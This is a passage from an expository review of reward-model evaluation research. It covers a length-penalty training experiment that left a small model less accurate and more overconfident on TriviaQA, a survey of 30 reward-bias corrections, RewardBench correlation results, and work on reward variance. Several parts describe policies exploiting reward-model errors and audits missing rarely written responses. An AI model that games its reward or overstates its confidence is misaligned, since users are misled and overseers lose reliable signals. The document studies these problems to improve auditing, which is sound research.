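Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The reward was the Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B score minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each penalty level, for 600 steps each.

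They then measured response length on held-out prompts and accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA. MMLU is multiple choice, and TriviaQA has quiz questions that the policy answers in its own words. For TriviaQA, the policy also stated the probability that its answer was right. The row on separating right from wrong answers shows how well that probability distinguishes them, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

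| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Separating right from wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the later shifts. Lamparth and colleagues classify the strongest penalty as harmful substitution, though a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered it a success.

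Without a length penalty, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24, and with the strongest penalty by 0.43. Of that 0.19 increase, 0.15 came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher stated confidence. Stating 84% instead of 80% does not make an answer wrong, so the penalty probably caused both changes, perhaps by favoring terse, direct answers. This is clear evidence that a length penalty can harm other qualities of the responses, but weaker evidence that the policy gave up length in exchange for confidence.

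Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward model gave higher scores to the trained policy's more confident responses. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model strongly penalizes hedges, which makes the explanation plausible. But the theorem requires averages over the training prompts. Those were general requests, while the confidence figures come from quiz questions, so the experiment does not quite meet this requirement.

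The 8-point penalty was also severe, since a sister model scored chosen responses an average of 4 to 7 points above rejected ones on three preference datasets. Training without a penalty had lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, and the 4-point penalty was enough to undo that. At 4 points, the changes in confidence and accuracy were not statistically significant, though four runs may be too few to detect a small effect. Even at 8 points, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

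Lamparth and colleagues set the size of the penalty by hand instead of basing it on measured reliance, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary audit would have approved it. Their re-test of the length calibration is closer to such a case, because the calibration passed the pooled check but made some selections worse.

The training experiment covers one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. Comparing averages can miss a change that makes half the responses more confident and the other half less so. The policy may also have changed in ways nobody measured, such as politeness or formatting.

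### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in reward models or in preference training more generally. None came with enough evidence to establish success under their definition.

For five methods, the true reward fell in at least one setting. One of these methods balances the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in the training data. On WebGPT, a dataset of comparisons between answers to questions, balancing changed the correlation between length and score from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On another dataset, a policy trained with a reward model trained on balanced data won 44% of comparisons with a policy trained in the usual way. Two of the five methods, the length calibration and the linear probe, count as failures only because of the authors' own re-tests.

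Twelve other methods improved the trained or selected responses, but their developers checked too few other features to rule out substitution. The most thorough checks covered length and refusals. For the remaining thirteen methods, nobody had measured the correction's effect on a policy's true reward separately from other changes. No study in the survey measured confidence in a trained policy's responses.

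The survey mainly shows that researchers have rarely looked for side effects where they would appear. A method that hasn't been fully checked may still work, and the twelve with better responses give some reason to think that many do. Contaminated success may also be enough for a developer who cares more about a large gain in accuracy than a small drift in tone.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

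Other researchers have found that a reward model's score on a fixed benchmark predicts its usefulness better for some uses than for others. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results on these tests.

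They then trained the same language model with 17 of the reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Before training, it averaged 54.1 points over nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised it to about 60. The benchmark could therefore identify poor reward models but couldn't rank the decent ones. Results were much worse when the reward model was built from a different model than the one being trained, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Some of these reward models had among the highest benchmark scores.

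Best-of-16 can only return responses that the starting policy has already written, while training can move the policy towards responses it would rarely write. This may be why the benchmark predicts a reward model's performance in best-of-16 better than its performance in training. These results are consistent with the insufficiency theorem but don't test it directly, because Malik and colleagues changed the reward model and kept the starting policy fixed.

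The original RewardBench has the same problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models of its time, higher scores on that benchmark went with worse policies after training. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results.

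### Accurate rankings and slow training

A benchmark that measures only accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of the reward over the starting policy's responses to a prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Suppose a policy produces responses A and B equally often and almost never produces C. One reward model scores A, B and C as 1, 0 and 10, and another scores them as 0.1, 0 and 10. If C is best and B is worst, both models rank every pair correctly, so a benchmark containing all three responses would give both full marks. But the variance of the scores over the policy's usual responses is about 0.25 for the first model and 0.0025 for the second, so the second provides very little training signal for favoring A over B.

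Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If V is eight times smaller, this minimum time doubles. They also prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at improving the true reward than one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly.

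In their main experiment, they trained a policy based on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and treated scores from another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They built reward models from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also compressed ArmoRM's scores to get a reward model with perfect rankings and low variance. The table shows four of the six reward models.

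| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect rankings, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model with perfect rankings improved the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones. Of the three trained models in the table, an auditor using UltraFeedback responses would choose the one trained only on such responses. But Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own worked poorly for training, and the policy tended to exploit their errors.

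Across the six reward models, the increase in true reward after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy predicted it best, at 0.94. Because there were six models, and one was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, these figures are more an illustration of the argument than an estimate of a general relationship. Razin and colleagues also note that accuracy matters more in longer training, when the policy has time to exploit the reward model's errors.

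They then trained several starting policies with four publicly available reward models. The best reward model varied with the starting policy. One of the four had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its scores the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward. A developer therefore needs to measure both accuracy and variance on the responses of the policy to be trained.

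### Responses the starting policy rarely writes

All of this favors auditing responses that the policy is likely to write, but nobody knows in advance which responses optimization will make likely. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain response once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it 14 points above all the others. With $\beta = 1$, optimization multiplies its probability relative to the rest by $e^{14}$, about 1.2 million, so the best policy writes it 55% of the time. An auditor who samples 10,000 responses from the starting policy has a 1% chance of seeing it.

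The length-penalty experiment used $\beta = 0.02$. At that value, a lead of 0.28 points would be enough for the same change if training reached the best policy, but training for 600 steps surely stops far short of it.

A reward for something so unusual is plausible. The reward model in that experiment is the one that rewards triple spaces, a preference Wang and colleagues would not have found by sampling alone.

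A short training run can show how one policy changed, but another run may produce different changes, as the wide interval for TriviaQA accuracy suggests. Testing every unusual response is impossible, and most will never matter, since a policy need not learn every feature that its reward model favors. Lamparth and colleagues suggest using automated searches to extend the list of unwanted features, then measuring those features again in the trained policy's responses. Even then, they write, a good result establishes only "no substitution within the measured panel", because the policy may have changed in ways the list doesn't cover.
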